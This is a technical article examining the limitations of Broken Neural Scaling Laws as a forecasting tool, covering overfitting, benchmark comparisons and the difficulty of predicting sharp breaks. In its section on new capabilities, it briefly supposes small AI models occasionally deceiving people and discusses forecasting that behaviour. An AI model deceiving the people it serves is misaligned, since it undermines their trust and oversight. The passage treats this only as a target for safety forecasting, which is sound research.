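# Criticisms and limitations of Broken Neural Scaling Laws as a forecasting tool

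## The formula and the evidence its authors gave for it

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's measured performance to a quantity its developers increase, such as the number of training examples, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of training computation. Researchers measure a series of small models, fit the formula to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model would perform. Even the small-scale measurements can take a lot of computation. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, describes evaluations across thousands of saved model states or millions of samples.

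A Broken Neural Scaling Law (BNSL) is a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly end to end, so it can follow curves that bend, level off or reverse. Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger introduced it in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. They meant it to forecast, among other things, new capabilities in AI systems and behaviours such as deception. Fitting a curve to existing measurements is easier than forecasting where it goes next, and the main technical objections to BNSL concern the forecasting.

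### Where a straight line fails

The simplest scaling law is a single power law, y = βx^(−k), where x is the quantity being increased and y is the model's error. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log β − k·log x, which is a straight line with slope −k when both axes are logarithmic. If k is 0.1, every tenfold increase in x multiplies the error by about 0.79, at any scale. A forecaster can therefore fit a straight line to the measured points and extend it to larger values of x.

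A straight line cannot fit some scaling curves. In double descent, error falls as the model or dataset grows, then rises for a while, then falls again. Other tasks show little progress over a long stretch and then improve steeply. Arithmetic is the best-known example. A small transformer (the network design behind most language models) that learns four-digit addition from a few hundred examples gets most of its improvement late in the curve, so a line through the early, nearly flat points would forecast almost no improvement.

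### The equation

BNSL keeps the power law and multiplies it by a correction for each change of slope:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), with the product running from i = 1 to n.

Here y is the performance measure and x the quantity being scaled. The number n counts the breaks, the regions where the curve passes from one slope to another on a log-log plot, so a curve with n breaks has n + 1 nearly straight segments. The other constants have these meanings:

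- a is the limit that y approaches however large x becomes, such as an error rate that no amount of data will remove.
- b sets the height of the curve, as the intercept does for an ordinary straight line.
- c₀ sets the slope of the first segment, which is −c₀.
- cᵢ is the change of slope at break i. A positive value makes the curve fall faster. A negative value flattens it or, if large enough, turns it upward.
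- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- fᵢ is the sharpness of break i. A value near zero gives an abrupt corner, a larger one a long gentle bend.

The bracket joins one power law to the next. When x is far below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the 1 is negligible and the bracket is roughly (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c·f cancels the f and leaves (x/d)^(−c), an extra power law that steepens the slope by c. The constant f therefore affects the curve mainly near the break. Each break adds three constants to estimate.

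With a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1 and a single sharp break at d₁ = 10^6 with c₁ = 0.4, the error below a million is x^(−0.1), which falls to about 0.251 at the break. Beyond the break, the slope changes from −0.1 to −0.5. Increasing x from 10^6 to 10^8 therefore multiplies the error by 100^(−0.5), or one tenth, leaving it at about 0.025. Extending only the first segment to 10^8 would have given a prediction of 0.158, more than six times too high. Changing f barely alters the endpoint. With f = 1, which gives a very gentle bend, the error at 10^8 is still about 0.025, though at the break it is 0.19 instead of 0.251.

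Double descent needs two breaks, one with a negative c that turns the curve upward and another with a positive c that turns it down again.

Astrophysicists were already routinely using smoothly broken power laws before 2022, for instance to describe the energy spectrum of cosmic rays, and Caballero and colleagues credit that literature as their inspiration. They also acknowledge that Hernandez and colleagues wrote down a nearly equivalent one-break formula in 2021, in work on transfer learning, but did not fit it to data. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues added the general family with any number of breaks and a large set of tests.

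### The four earlier forms

Those tests compared BNSL with four simpler formulas, labelled M1 to M4. The labels come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which proposed M4 and introduced the benchmark later used to compare all five formulas. In the table, β, γ, k and α are constants to fit, ε∞ is the best achievable error and ε₀ is the error of random guessing.

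| Form | Formula | Can it reverse direction? | Can it have an inflection point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = βx^(−k) | No | No |
| M2 | y = ε∞ + βx^(−k) | No | No |
| M3 | y = β(1/x + γ)^k | No | No |
| M4 | (y − ε∞)/(ε₀ − y)^α = βx^(−k) | No | Yes |

An inflection point here means a point where the curve, drawn on ordinary axes, changes the direction in which it bends. The curve has one when performance on a task stays near random guessing, then improves quickly, then levels off. Caballero and colleagues differentiated M1, M2 and M3 twice and showed that none of them can produce an inflection point, because the second derivative never reaches zero for any permitted values of the constants. The first derivative never changes sign either, so the formulas cannot produce double descent. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes the same point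 about M1 to M3 and notes that real curves often start out flat and only gradually settle into a power law.

M4 can model the flat start because its constant α controls how long the curve stays near the random-guessing level. Setting α to zero turns M4 back into M2. But M4 gives x as a function of y, so each error level corresponds to exactly one scale. M4 therefore cannot represent a curve that falls, rises and falls again, because such a curve passes through some error levels more than once.

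These arguments establish that BNSL can express shapes the other four formulas cannot, but not that it can predict those shapes in advance.

### The benchmark

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues objected that earlier work on scaling laws usually reported the constants that best fitted the data and seldom checked whether those constants predicted performance at larger scales. Their example was a vision transformer, an image-recognition network, trained on growing portions of a Google dataset of 300 million images. They fitted M2 with exponents ranging from about −0.24 to −0.40, and the curves nearly coincided across the measured range. An exponent of −0.24 fitted the smaller scales best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for larger scales, beyond a billion training examples seen.

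So the benchmark scores extrapolation. For each curve, the researcher fits a formula to the measurements at smaller scales, predicts the held-out points at larger scales and compares the predictions with what the models actually did. The score is the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ (log yⱼ − log ŷⱼ)² ),

where yⱼ is a measured value, ŷⱼ the prediction for it and N the number of held-out points. Because the error is in logarithms, it measures relative misses. Predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 costs about 0.01, and so does predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.099. In the example with a break at 10^6, predicting 0.158 instead of 0.025 would cost about 1.84.

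The image part of the benchmark has 72 curves, which come from six networks (three designs in two sizes each). The researchers trained the networks on the Google dataset, then tested them on four image-classification tasks with 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. The language part has 20 curves, with ten from BIG-Bench (a large collection of language tasks), five from language models predicting the next token, and five from machine translation.

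The significance of a win depends heavily on how far the held-out points lie beyond the fitted ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cut each curve at half its largest scale, so the farthest prediction is for a model trained on twice as much data as the largest one in the fit. This is a fair test of a short forecast. The translation curves are weaker evidence because each has only one held-out point, at 512 million sentence pairs, after a fit to points up to 256 million.

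### What the comparison found

In the revised results, BNSL had the lowest extrapolation error on 50 of the 72 image curves (69.44%) and 15 of the 20 language curves (75%). In the first version, from October 2022, its shares were 63.89% and 55%, and the runners-up had 13.89% on images and 25% on language. BNSL came first by a wide margin in both versions. M4, the previous leader, had won more than 70% of the image curves when compared only with M1 to M3.

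A count of wins ignores their size, and the first version's tables contain many narrow wins and many large ones. On one ImageNet curve, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0055 against M4's 0.0080, a difference of about a quarter of one percent in the predicted error rate. On a curve from Caltech101, another image dataset, it won by a much larger gap, with 0.019 against 0.165. It also lost badly in some cases. On a BIG-Bench task about converting units of measurement, its RMSLE was 0.057, nearly forty times M3's 0.0015. Caballero and colleagues also reported that, on average, BNSL's error in that version was 0.86 times that of the previous best method. This 14% reduction is a real improvement, though a smaller one than the win percentages might suggest.

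Beyond the benchmark, the authors fitted BNSL to published curves from robotics, reinforcement learning, image generation, speech recognition, molecular modelling and many other fields, and held-out points fell near the fitted line in many plots. Some of these plots extrapolate by much more than a factor of two. In one, the authors used OpenAI's published GPT-4 results to predict a point with over 100,000 times as much training computation as the largest fitted point. But that plot has only one held-out point, and most of the additional plots include no competing formula, so they don't show whether a simpler one would have done as well.

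For double descent and arithmetic, by contrast, the simpler forms cannot match the shape of the curves. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to two double-descent curves from translation models, using two breaks for one of them, and it extrapolated both. For four-digit addition, they trained their own small transformer on datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged each point over more than a thousand training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. BNSL accurately predicted the held-out end of that curve, but only when the fitted points extended past the break.

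### Fitting, extrapolating and the "true" form

Caballero and colleagues made their strongest claim in the first version of the paper, where they placed "relatively high probability" on smoothly broken power laws being the "true" functional form for everything involving artificial neural networks, and invited others to disprove it. In the later text, they wrote more cautiously that variants of such laws are "perhaps" the true form of "many (all?)" of these things. The same sentence ends in a question mark on the conference slides, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws (BNSL)* (2023).

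A good fit does not show that BNSL can forecast. Its authors wrote from the start that part of the intuition behind it was that enough segments could fit any smooth curve, and that this left open whether it would extrapolate. Only its held-out predictions are evidence that it does. Three of the four authors, with a new co-author, later made the claim about fitting exact in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026). They extended BNSL to several inputs and observed that its logarithm has the structure of a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each break corresponds to one hidden unit. By a standard theorem about such networks, the formula can approximate any positive continuous curve as closely as one likes over any finite range of scales, given enough breaks.

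This makes the "true form" claim hard to test as it stands, because no measured curve could count against it if the number of breaks is unlimited. The claim becomes easier to test when someone fixes a small number of breaks in advance. The authors were stricter in practice than in theory, since nearly all the plots use just one break.

For curves that reverse direction, evidence in the 2026 paper favours a more restricted formula than the one its authors published in 2022. These curves include the double-descent curves that M1 to M4 could not represent. The authors report that the bend at a reversal always seems to follow the sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. This sum is a special case of BNSL in which the size of the slope change determines the sharpness (f₁ = 1/|c₁| in the notation above). They kept the adjustable sharpness for many of the other breaks.

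## Many free parameters and few data points

Every constant in a scaling law has to be estimated from the data, and BNSL has many. A BNSL with n breaks has 3 + 3n free parameters, three for the curve as a whole and three for each break, so it has six with one break and nine with two. By comparison, M1 has two, M2 has three and M4 has five. M3 has three as written in the table above, or four in the version that Caballero and colleagues analysed, which has an extra constant term.

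The count can be lower in practice. When a curve begins with a flat stretch where the model is only guessing, c₀ is zero and b is the random-guessing error minus a. A researcher who can work out the guessing error from the task then has only four constants to fit for a one-break curve. But the researcher also has to choose n. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the last few fitted points, trying several values of n on the rest, and keeping the value that best predicts the points set aside. This is sensible for a long series of measurements but hard to do with a short one.

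### How a flexible formula fits noise

A formula overfits when it matches random variation in the measurements as well as the underlying trend. Some variation is unavoidable, because two training runs of the same network start from different random conditions and give slightly different results. A formula with two constants cannot pass through six scattered points, so the scatter shows up as error. A formula with six constants can often pass through all six points or very close to them. The fit then looks excellent, with little or no error left to show the researcher that part of it is noise.

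Suppose the true error is x^(−0.1), and a researcher measures it at six scales, each double the one before. The first five measurements are exact, but the sixth is 3% too low by chance. If the researcher fits M1, a straight line on the log-log plot, its prediction at 100 times the largest measured scale is only about 4% too low.

BNSL can match all six points exactly with a sharp break at the fifth point, where the slope steepens from −0.1 to about −0.144. Its prediction at the distant scale is then 21% too low. It can also match them exactly with the break midway between the fifth and sixth points on the logarithmic axis and a slope of about −0.188 afterwards, which makes the prediction 35% too low. The fit to the six points is therefore no basis for choosing between the two curves.

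More data points help only if they fall in useful places. Twenty measurements along a straight stretch provide almost no information about the sharpness of a later bend. Averaging over many seeds also helps because it reduces scatter that a flexible formula could fit as a break, but each extra seed requires another training run.

### The smallest samples in the paper

Some of the appendix plots in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* have about as many points as the formula has constants. For one set of language tasks, Caballero and colleagues used published results for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes. They fitted BNSL, which has six constants if it has one break, to the results for the seven smaller models and predicted the result for the largest, which is more than ten times the size of the next largest.

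The predictions were accurate, but the tasks had been selected. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* explains that these were examples where the variation between seeds was low enough for seven points to suffice, and that many other tasks plotted against model size would need considerably more. The GPT-3 plots are therefore evidence that seven points can be enough, but not of how often they are.

A plot of context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, has even fewer points. It uses results for CoLT5, a model built for long documents, at four lengths from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens (word fragments). At least one point is held out, so the fit uses three at most. Infinitely many six-constant curves pass exactly through three points, and they give different values for the fourth. The curve the fitting program returns depends on where it starts searching, so a good prediction here is very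 weak support for the formula.

In another plot, of language models trained to imitate a prompted model, only one fitted point lies beyond the break. The authors count this as a success for BNSL, arguing that one point cannot determine a slope, so the formula must have used the points before the break to extrapolate as well as it did. That is true, but the example above also had only one point past a supposed break, and very different forecasts were compatible with it.

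Caballero and colleagues listed the need for enough measurements as a potential limitation, writing that a small number "sometimes may not be sufficient" to fit and extrapolate BNSL accurately. They also worried that large technology companies might end up with considerably better forecasts than universities because the companies can pay for more training runs.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the 2026 follow-up, Caballero and colleagues tested how the number of points affects extrapolation. They used sparse parity, an artificial task in which a network sees 40 bits and must learn whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. They fitted their newer formula to between 9 and 900 points and reported accurate extrapolation even with a small number. This is encouraging, but sparse parity is unusually convenient because researchers can generate as much training data as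 they want and the networks take little compute to train.

### What the held-out points show

The best defence against the charge of overfitting is that every plot in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) includes at least one held-out point, which a formula that had mostly fitted noise would usually miss. The paper also rarely uses more than one break. If extra constants generally made forecasts worse, BNSL would not have beaten formulas with fewer constants on most of the benchmark's image curves.

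BNSL lost most often on one dataset, though. It won 42 of the 54 curves from the other three image datasets but only 8 of the 18 from Caltech101. It had the largest error of the five formulas on five of those 18 curves, all from MLP-Mixers, one of the three network designs in the benchmark. The table gives the extrapolation errors (RMSLE) for all six Mixer curves on Caltech101.

| Network | Labelled examples per category | M1 | M4 | BNSL |
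|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Mixer | 5 | 0.243 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Smaller Mixer | 10 | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Smaller Mixer | 25 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| Larger Mixer | 5 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| Larger Mixer | 10 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| Larger Mixer | 25 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.149 |

For the larger Mixer with ten examples per category, the simplest formula in the comparison gave the better forecast. Its error of 0.125 corresponds to a typical miss of roughly 13%, compared with roughly 24% for an error of 0.213.

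Overfitting is a natural explanation, because M1 is a special case of BNSL in which a and c₁ are zero. (M3 is another, with f₁ = 1 and c₁ = −c₀.) If the fitting program works properly, BNSL must therefore match the fitted points at least as closely as M1 does. When M1 then predicts the held-out points better, BNSL's extra constants have fitted a pattern that did not continue. The authors suspect that the fitted points ended near or before a break and were too few for the program to tell a break from noise.

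Even on Caltech101, BNSL had the lowest average error of the five formulas over the 18 curves, at 0.077 compared with 0.089 for M4. Its flexibility lowered the average error there but also produced some of the largest errors on individual curves. This is a drawback for a forecaster who has only one curve to extend and cannot know in advance whether BNSL will extrapolate it well.

### Constants without a mechanism

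Another objection to BNSL is that it has many constants with no causal justification. The formula doesn't explain why a break occurs at a particular scale or why it is sharp or gentle. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) contrast BNSL with their own formula on this point, noting that the positions and shapes of BNSL's breaks are fitted rather than derived from the size of the model or dataset.

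Their alternative has eight fitted constants, more than a one-break BNSL. But seven belong to terms with a stated cause: a model that is too small, training that is too short, or too little data for a model of that size. The eighth is the lowest achievable loss. They also calculate the worst plausible loss from the task before fitting, and no choice of the fitted constants can push a prediction above it. For a ten-way classification task, this limit is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, which is the loss of a model that treats all ten answers as equally likely.

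A descriptive formula can forecast well without a mechanism, so BNSL's lack of one does not show that its predictions are wrong. The lack of a mechanism matters most when data are scarce. If a fit to seven points contains a break, a mechanism would give the researcher a separate reason to believe or doubt that the break is real. With BNSL, the researcher has only the seven points to judge by.

### Charging for extra constants

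Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used a standard statistical method to decide whether extra constants in a scaling law were worth having. They calculated the optical properties of 201,361 metallic compounds and trained three networks to predict them, using seven subsets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials and averaging each measurement over three seeds.

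To choose between formulas, they used the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples, or AICc. The score has one part that grows as the curve misses the points by more and another that grows with the number of constants. The lowest total wins. For k constants and N points, the charge for constants is 2k + (2k² + 2k)/(N − k − 1), which becomes severe when k is close to N:

| Constants (k) | Charge with 7 points | Charge with 20 points |
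|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 70 | 14.3 |
| 6 | undefined (division by zero) | 18.5 |

AICc can't be used to score a full one-break BNSL on seven data points. Großmann and colleagues compared four smaller formulas with two to four constants each: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two broken power laws.

For dataset size, a broken power law with three constants had the best score for all three networks (lower is better). It scored −57.7, −44.9 and −57.7, compared with −36.2, −34.9 and −39.9 for the plain power law. Adding a floor to the plain power law raised its score by exactly 7 each time, which is the penalty for a third constant, so the floor did not improve the fit.

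The winning formula is a heavily restricted BNSL. It has no floor (a = 0), a fixed sharpness (f₁ = 1) and a height that depends on the position of the break. The last restriction is slightly artificial, because it forces the loss at the break to be about 0.85 whatever the units. But the version with a free height, which has four constants, still beat the plain power law for every network, by between 3.9 and 13.7 points.

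To describe scaling with the number of parameters, Großmann and colleagues preferred a power law with a floor. The results clearly favoured it for two of the three networks and favoured a break by 1.4 points for the third. They considered that margin too small to matter and used the same formula for all three networks so that they could compare them.

This is good evidence that breaks in data scaling can be real, since the break improved the fit enough to outweigh a harsh penalty, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasting. The fit used all seven points, with no larger dataset held out to test it. The break falls between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials, so only two or three of the seven points lie beyond it. Because the bend is gentle, the curves had also not reached their final slope by the largest dataset, so the fitted slopes of −0.38 to −0.42 beyond the break are partly extrapolations.

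### One input at a time

BNSL has a single input, x, but a developer planning a large training run must choose the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training together. To use BNSL, the developer must hold all but one of these fixed or combine them into one quantity, such as total computation. Bryant and Liu note that combining them is standard practice and that the resulting single curve cannot separate the effects of model size, data and training time.

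When Großmann and colleagues varied dataset size and model size together in the materials study, the shape of the data curve depended on model size. The curves for the smallest networks began to level off at around 40,000 materials. Networks with about a million parameters followed a plain power law, and the break reappeared only in larger ones. The single-input fits used networks of about ten million parameters, so a forecaster who applied the break from those fits to a network a tenth of the size would have been wrong.

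A joint formula can also make better use of scarce data. Großmann and colleagues described the whole grid of model and dataset sizes with five constants, whereas fitting a separate one-break BNSL would take six constants for each model size.

### Constraints and flexibility

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues call their extension of BNSL to several inputs UNSL. They also carried out an ablation, a test in which researchers remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. They compared UNSL with three less structured versions:

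- A1 is the most direct extension of BNSL. It multiplies the inputs together and leaves the sharpness of every break free.
- A2 adds a floor and a separate term for each input that can hold performance back, such as a shortage of data.
- A3 adds limits on how bad performance can get, and terms for settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), which help up to a point and then do harm.
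- UNSL adds a term for the overfitting that occurs when a network trains repeatedly on the same data.

With enough breaks, all four are equally expressive, but they differ in which curves they produce easily. The table shows the share of tasks on which each extrapolated best, and its error on two tasks where three inputs vary at once.

| Formula | Image tasks won | Language tasks won | Error, ImageNet | Error, language |
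|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8.70% | 0% | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| A2 | 8.70% | 11.11% | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| A3 | 21.74% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| UNSL | 60.87% | 88.89% | 0.017 | 0.008 |

The samples are small, with 23 image tasks and nine language tasks. A3's zero for language also means little, because on eight of the nine tasks the networks never saw the same data twice, and UNSL then reduces to A3. But extrapolation clearly tended to improve as the formula's structure better reflected how networks behave.

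A further experiment makes it harder to attribute this to the number of constants. Caballero and colleagues gave UNSL and a less structured formula the same number of constants, and fitted both to results from a small network as they varied the learning rate, the spread of its initial weights and the number of training steps. The errors on the points used for fitting were similar, 0.035 for UNSL and 0.038 for the other formula, so the fit alone gave little reason to choose between them. On the held-out points, the errors were 0.051 for UNSL and 0.081 for the other formula.

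These results count against the simplest version of the overfitting objection, that fewer constants are always better. The comparison included two simpler published formulas for several inputs, one with only five constants, and neither performed best on any task. The results also count against unrestricted flexibility, since a direct extension of BNSL could represent everything UNSL could but usually gave worse forecasts.

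Tying the sharpness at reversals likewise removes one constant for each such break. But sharpness could not be restricted everywhere. On sparse parity, fixing it at 1 gave poor fits and poor extrapolations over part of the range, while leaving it free gave good ones. So some of BNSL's flexibility is necessary, but it is hard to know where. The tests of UNSL vary two or more inputs together, so they don't show how much the same constraints would improve forecasts on the original single-input benchmark.

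## Whether a break can be predicted before it is observed

Even with good estimates of the constants, a forecast can fail if the curve has a break at a scale that nobody has measured. Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that BNSL describes the segments researchers have already seen but gives them no way to tell when the next break will come. The commenter therefore wondered whether readers could learn much from the paper.

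Caballero replied that whether a break can be predicted before it is observed depends on its sharpness constant f. If f is large enough, the break is wide, and a researcher can work out where it will fall from measurements taken before it, although this takes a very large number of seeds. Sharp breaks, where f is small enough, can't be predicted this way.

### What a coming break does to the curve

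A BNSL with one break multiplies the initial power law by (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁). Below the break this multiplier is close to 1, and its small difference from 1 is the only evidence of the break in the earlier measurements.

The curve in the first worked example has its break at 10^6 and c₁ = 0.4. At half the break's scale, with f₁ = 1, the multiplier is 1.5^(−0.4), or about 0.85, so the coming break already lowers the error by about 15%. With f₁ = 0.05, the term (1/2)^(1/f₁) becomes (1/2)^20, or roughly one millionth, and the small exponent outside the bracket shrinks its effect further, so the error is lower by only about two parts in 100 million.

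The table repeats the calculation for several values of f₁. The last column shows how many training runs at that scale would make the random error of their average as small as the effect. It assumes that individual runs vary by 3% and that the researcher already knows the first segment exactly.

| Sharpness (f₁) | Reduction in error at half the break's scale | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1 |
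| 0.5 | 4.4% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | about 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.004% | about 590,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002% | about 2.5 trillion |

These counts are optimistic because in practice the researcher has to estimate the first segment from the same noisy data. Measuring closer to the break helps, but for a sharp break the measurements have to be very close. The effect doesn't reach 1% until about 98% of the break's scale when f₁ = 0.05, compared with about one fortieth of that scale when f₁ = 1.

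Even when a bend is visible early, it is hard to tell from it how large the break will be or where it will occur. Well below the break, the multiplier is approximately 1 − c₁f₁(x/d₁)^(1/f₁). The size of the break, c₁, and its position, d₁, affect this expression only through the ratio c₁/d₁^(1/f₁), so a large break far away can produce nearly the same early bend as a smaller one nearby.

For example, with f₁ = 1, doubling both constants gives a break at two million with c₁ = 0.8. Up to x = 500,000, this curve differs from the original by at most 1.6%, and small changes to b and c₀ would bring the two closer. But at 10^8, the original curve has an error of 0.025 and the new one 0.007. A researcher who saw the bend clearly at 500,000 could therefore still be wrong about the error at 10^8 by a factor of more than three.

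Curves that start flat are even harder to predict. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* points out that a flat stretch can mean either that performance has nearly reached its limit or that it has yet to start improving.

### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested this limit with their four-digit addition experiment. The transformer was tiny, with one block and two attention heads (the parts that relate one position in the text to another), and each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor. However, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size took a lot of computation.

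On the arithmetic task, the curve turns into a much steeper power law at a break of about 415 training examples. BNSL extrapolated accurately only when the fit included results from datasets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break. By that size, the rapid improvement that makes arithmetic a famous case of "emergence" was already under way. The largest dataset had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest fitted size.

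Noise could explain why the fit needed points so far past the break, so the authors also tested BNSL without noise. They generated artificial points from the BNSL they had fitted to the addition results, which is what infinitely many seeds would give if the formula were exactly right, and then fitted BNSL to those points. Even in this test, which was about as favourable to BNSL as possible, accurate extrapolation required points from sizes of at least 415, essentially the break itself. Noise therefore accounts for the difference between 415 and 720, but not for the failure to extrapolate accurately from sizes below 415.

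The figure of 415 is a practical threshold for one curve and one kind of fitting program. Mathematically, the multiplier is never exactly 1, so perfect measurements from any range below the break would contain some information about it. But ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. At one eighth of the break's scale, a break with c₁ = 0.4 and f₁ = 0.05 changes the error by about two parts in 10^20, which is lost to rounding. A more precise program might lower the threshold in a simulation, but it would help little with real training runs, where the noise is far larger than the rounding error.

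The authors drew three implications:

1. If a curve has a sharp enough break, there is a limit to how small the largest fitted scale can be for a perfect extrapolation, even with infinitely many seeds.
2. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, measurements from before that break are often useless for improving the forecast.

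The second implication, which the paper itself states, is almost the same as the LessWrong objection. Based on the third, "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" suggests that a forecaster can sometimes discard the points around an old, sharp break and fit a single-break BNSL to the rest.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues extended the formula to several inputs. It accurately extrapolated results on the sparse parity task, where a network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. However, a noiseless simulation again showed that the fitted points must come close enough to each break. With two inputs, such as model size and training steps, a break is a line across the plane instead of a point. The fitted runs need to approach that line only where it is nearest, so a researcher might be able to reach it with little compute by, say, training a small model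 for longer.

The same difficulty has come up outside the authors' work, in system identification, where engineers build models of physical systems such as motors from measured data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a break at about 10,000 data points and concludes that experiments with less data cannot predict performance beyond the break on their own. On the smooth stretch from about 8,000 to 64,000 points, smaller experiments were enough to predict performance with more data.

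### Which breaks the successful forecasts contain

Most of the plots in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* show the region around a single break, which the authors identified by fitting the smaller-scale points. The held-out points then test whether BNSL can predict the rest of the bend or the segment after it, but seldom whether it can predict another break.

Caballero and colleagues define "emergent" behaviour, "breakthroughs" and "phase transitions" as any scaling behaviour with at least one break. By that definition, nearly every plot in their paper shows emergent behaviour, including gentle bends that are well under way in the fitted data. Extrapolating such a bend is a real success, but it is different from forecasting a sudden ability before any model shows it.

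*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* attributes the poor Caltech101 forecasts to fitted points that ended near or before a break and were too few to tell it from noise. This explanation is based on inspecting the plots visually. The paper explains the failures on BIG-Bench in the same way.

If they are right, these curves are an example of the LessWrong objection, since nothing in the fit indicated that the forecast would fail. But an unseen break is easy to propose after a forecast fails, because almost any failed extrapolation looks like a change of slope. Refitting the curves with the held-out points included would test this explanation better than inspecting them by eye.

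An unseen break can't be the whole explanation either, because it should also hurt a plain power law. In the revised results, BNSL did not come first on three of the ten BIG-Bench curves, and M1, the plain power law, beat it on all three. On one of them, unit conversion with one example, BNSL had the worst RMSLE of the five formulas (0.0107, compared with 0.0083 for M1). As with the Mixer curves on Caltech101, BNSL's extra constants made the forecast worse, which fits the authors' remark about noise better than it fits an unseen break.

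If the data stop well short of a sharp break, a plain power law misses it just as BNSL does. This failure is therefore generally a reason to distrust long extrapolations of any kind, not to prefer a simpler formula.

BNSL may add fairly little in practice. In a comment reproduced in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Lukas Finnveden described the method as roughly finding the last straight segment on a log-log plot and extending it. Finnveden noted that this description leaves out slow bends, which BNSL would also extrapolate, but was unsure how much they matter. Finnveden also worried that the S-shaped language-model results under discussion were too noisy for anyone to extend a line from the last few points.

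Finnveden also noted that if the upper half of an S-shaped curve is a separate segment, the speed at which models first improve on random guessing may be of little use in predicting how quickly they approach perfect scores. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" makes a similar point in its third implication, that points before a sharp break often don't help predict what comes after it.

### The GPT-4 forecast

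The paper's accurate forecast of GPT-4's performance looks like the best reply to these objections. It extrapolated to more than 100,000 times the training computation of the largest fitted model to estimate how well GPT-4 would predict text in OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

A simpler formula had already predicted GPT-4's result on the same test with high accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the training computation. This formula is M2, a power law with a floor, and BNSL reduces to it when it has no breaks. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run.

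BNSL's extrapolation was at least ten times longer than OpenAI's, which counts in its favour. But the BNSL fit came after OpenAI had published the result, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* does not report whether M2 would have predicted the single held-out point equally well. OpenAI's success suggests that the code loss followed a smooth curve with no important new break over the last factor of 10,000, so neither forecast is much evidence about whether a break can be predicted before it is observed.

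OpenAI also forecast a more concrete ability, writing short Python programs that pass a set of tests. It fitted a plain power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate for models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then extrapolated to GPT-4. The forecasts were good for most of the problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. All the models behind the forecast therefore already had the ability, at least weakly.

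The same report gives an example of a reversal on the Hindsight Neglect task, where earlier models had done worse as they grew larger but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI cited it as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. BNSL can represent such a reversal once the data contain it. But if it is fitted only to the part where error is rising, it predicts that error will rise indefinitely, as the Bayesian study observes.

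### New capabilities and deception

There is reasonable evidence that BNSL can forecast how an existing bend will continue, but very little that it can predict a new break, unless the break is so wide that its effects already show in the data. The Bayesian study also treated unexpected future breaks as too difficult to predict and left them out of its model's training.

Caballero and colleagues hoped that BNSL would help prevent "unpleasant surprises" such as deception. If small models already deceive people occasionally, and the rate has started to climb, BNSL might help estimate how high it will go. But the most worrying surprise would be a behaviour that no smaller model had shown. To forecast that, BNSL would have to predict a new break, often from a flat line, and their results suggest that it cannot do this when the break is sharp.

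Some warning of a break may come from inside the network instead of from its performance curve. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each one abruptly learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it the first time. Howe tracked an internal component that attends to the previous token, which induction is known to depend on. The time at which this component formed predicted the order in which the runs learned induction (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 training steps.

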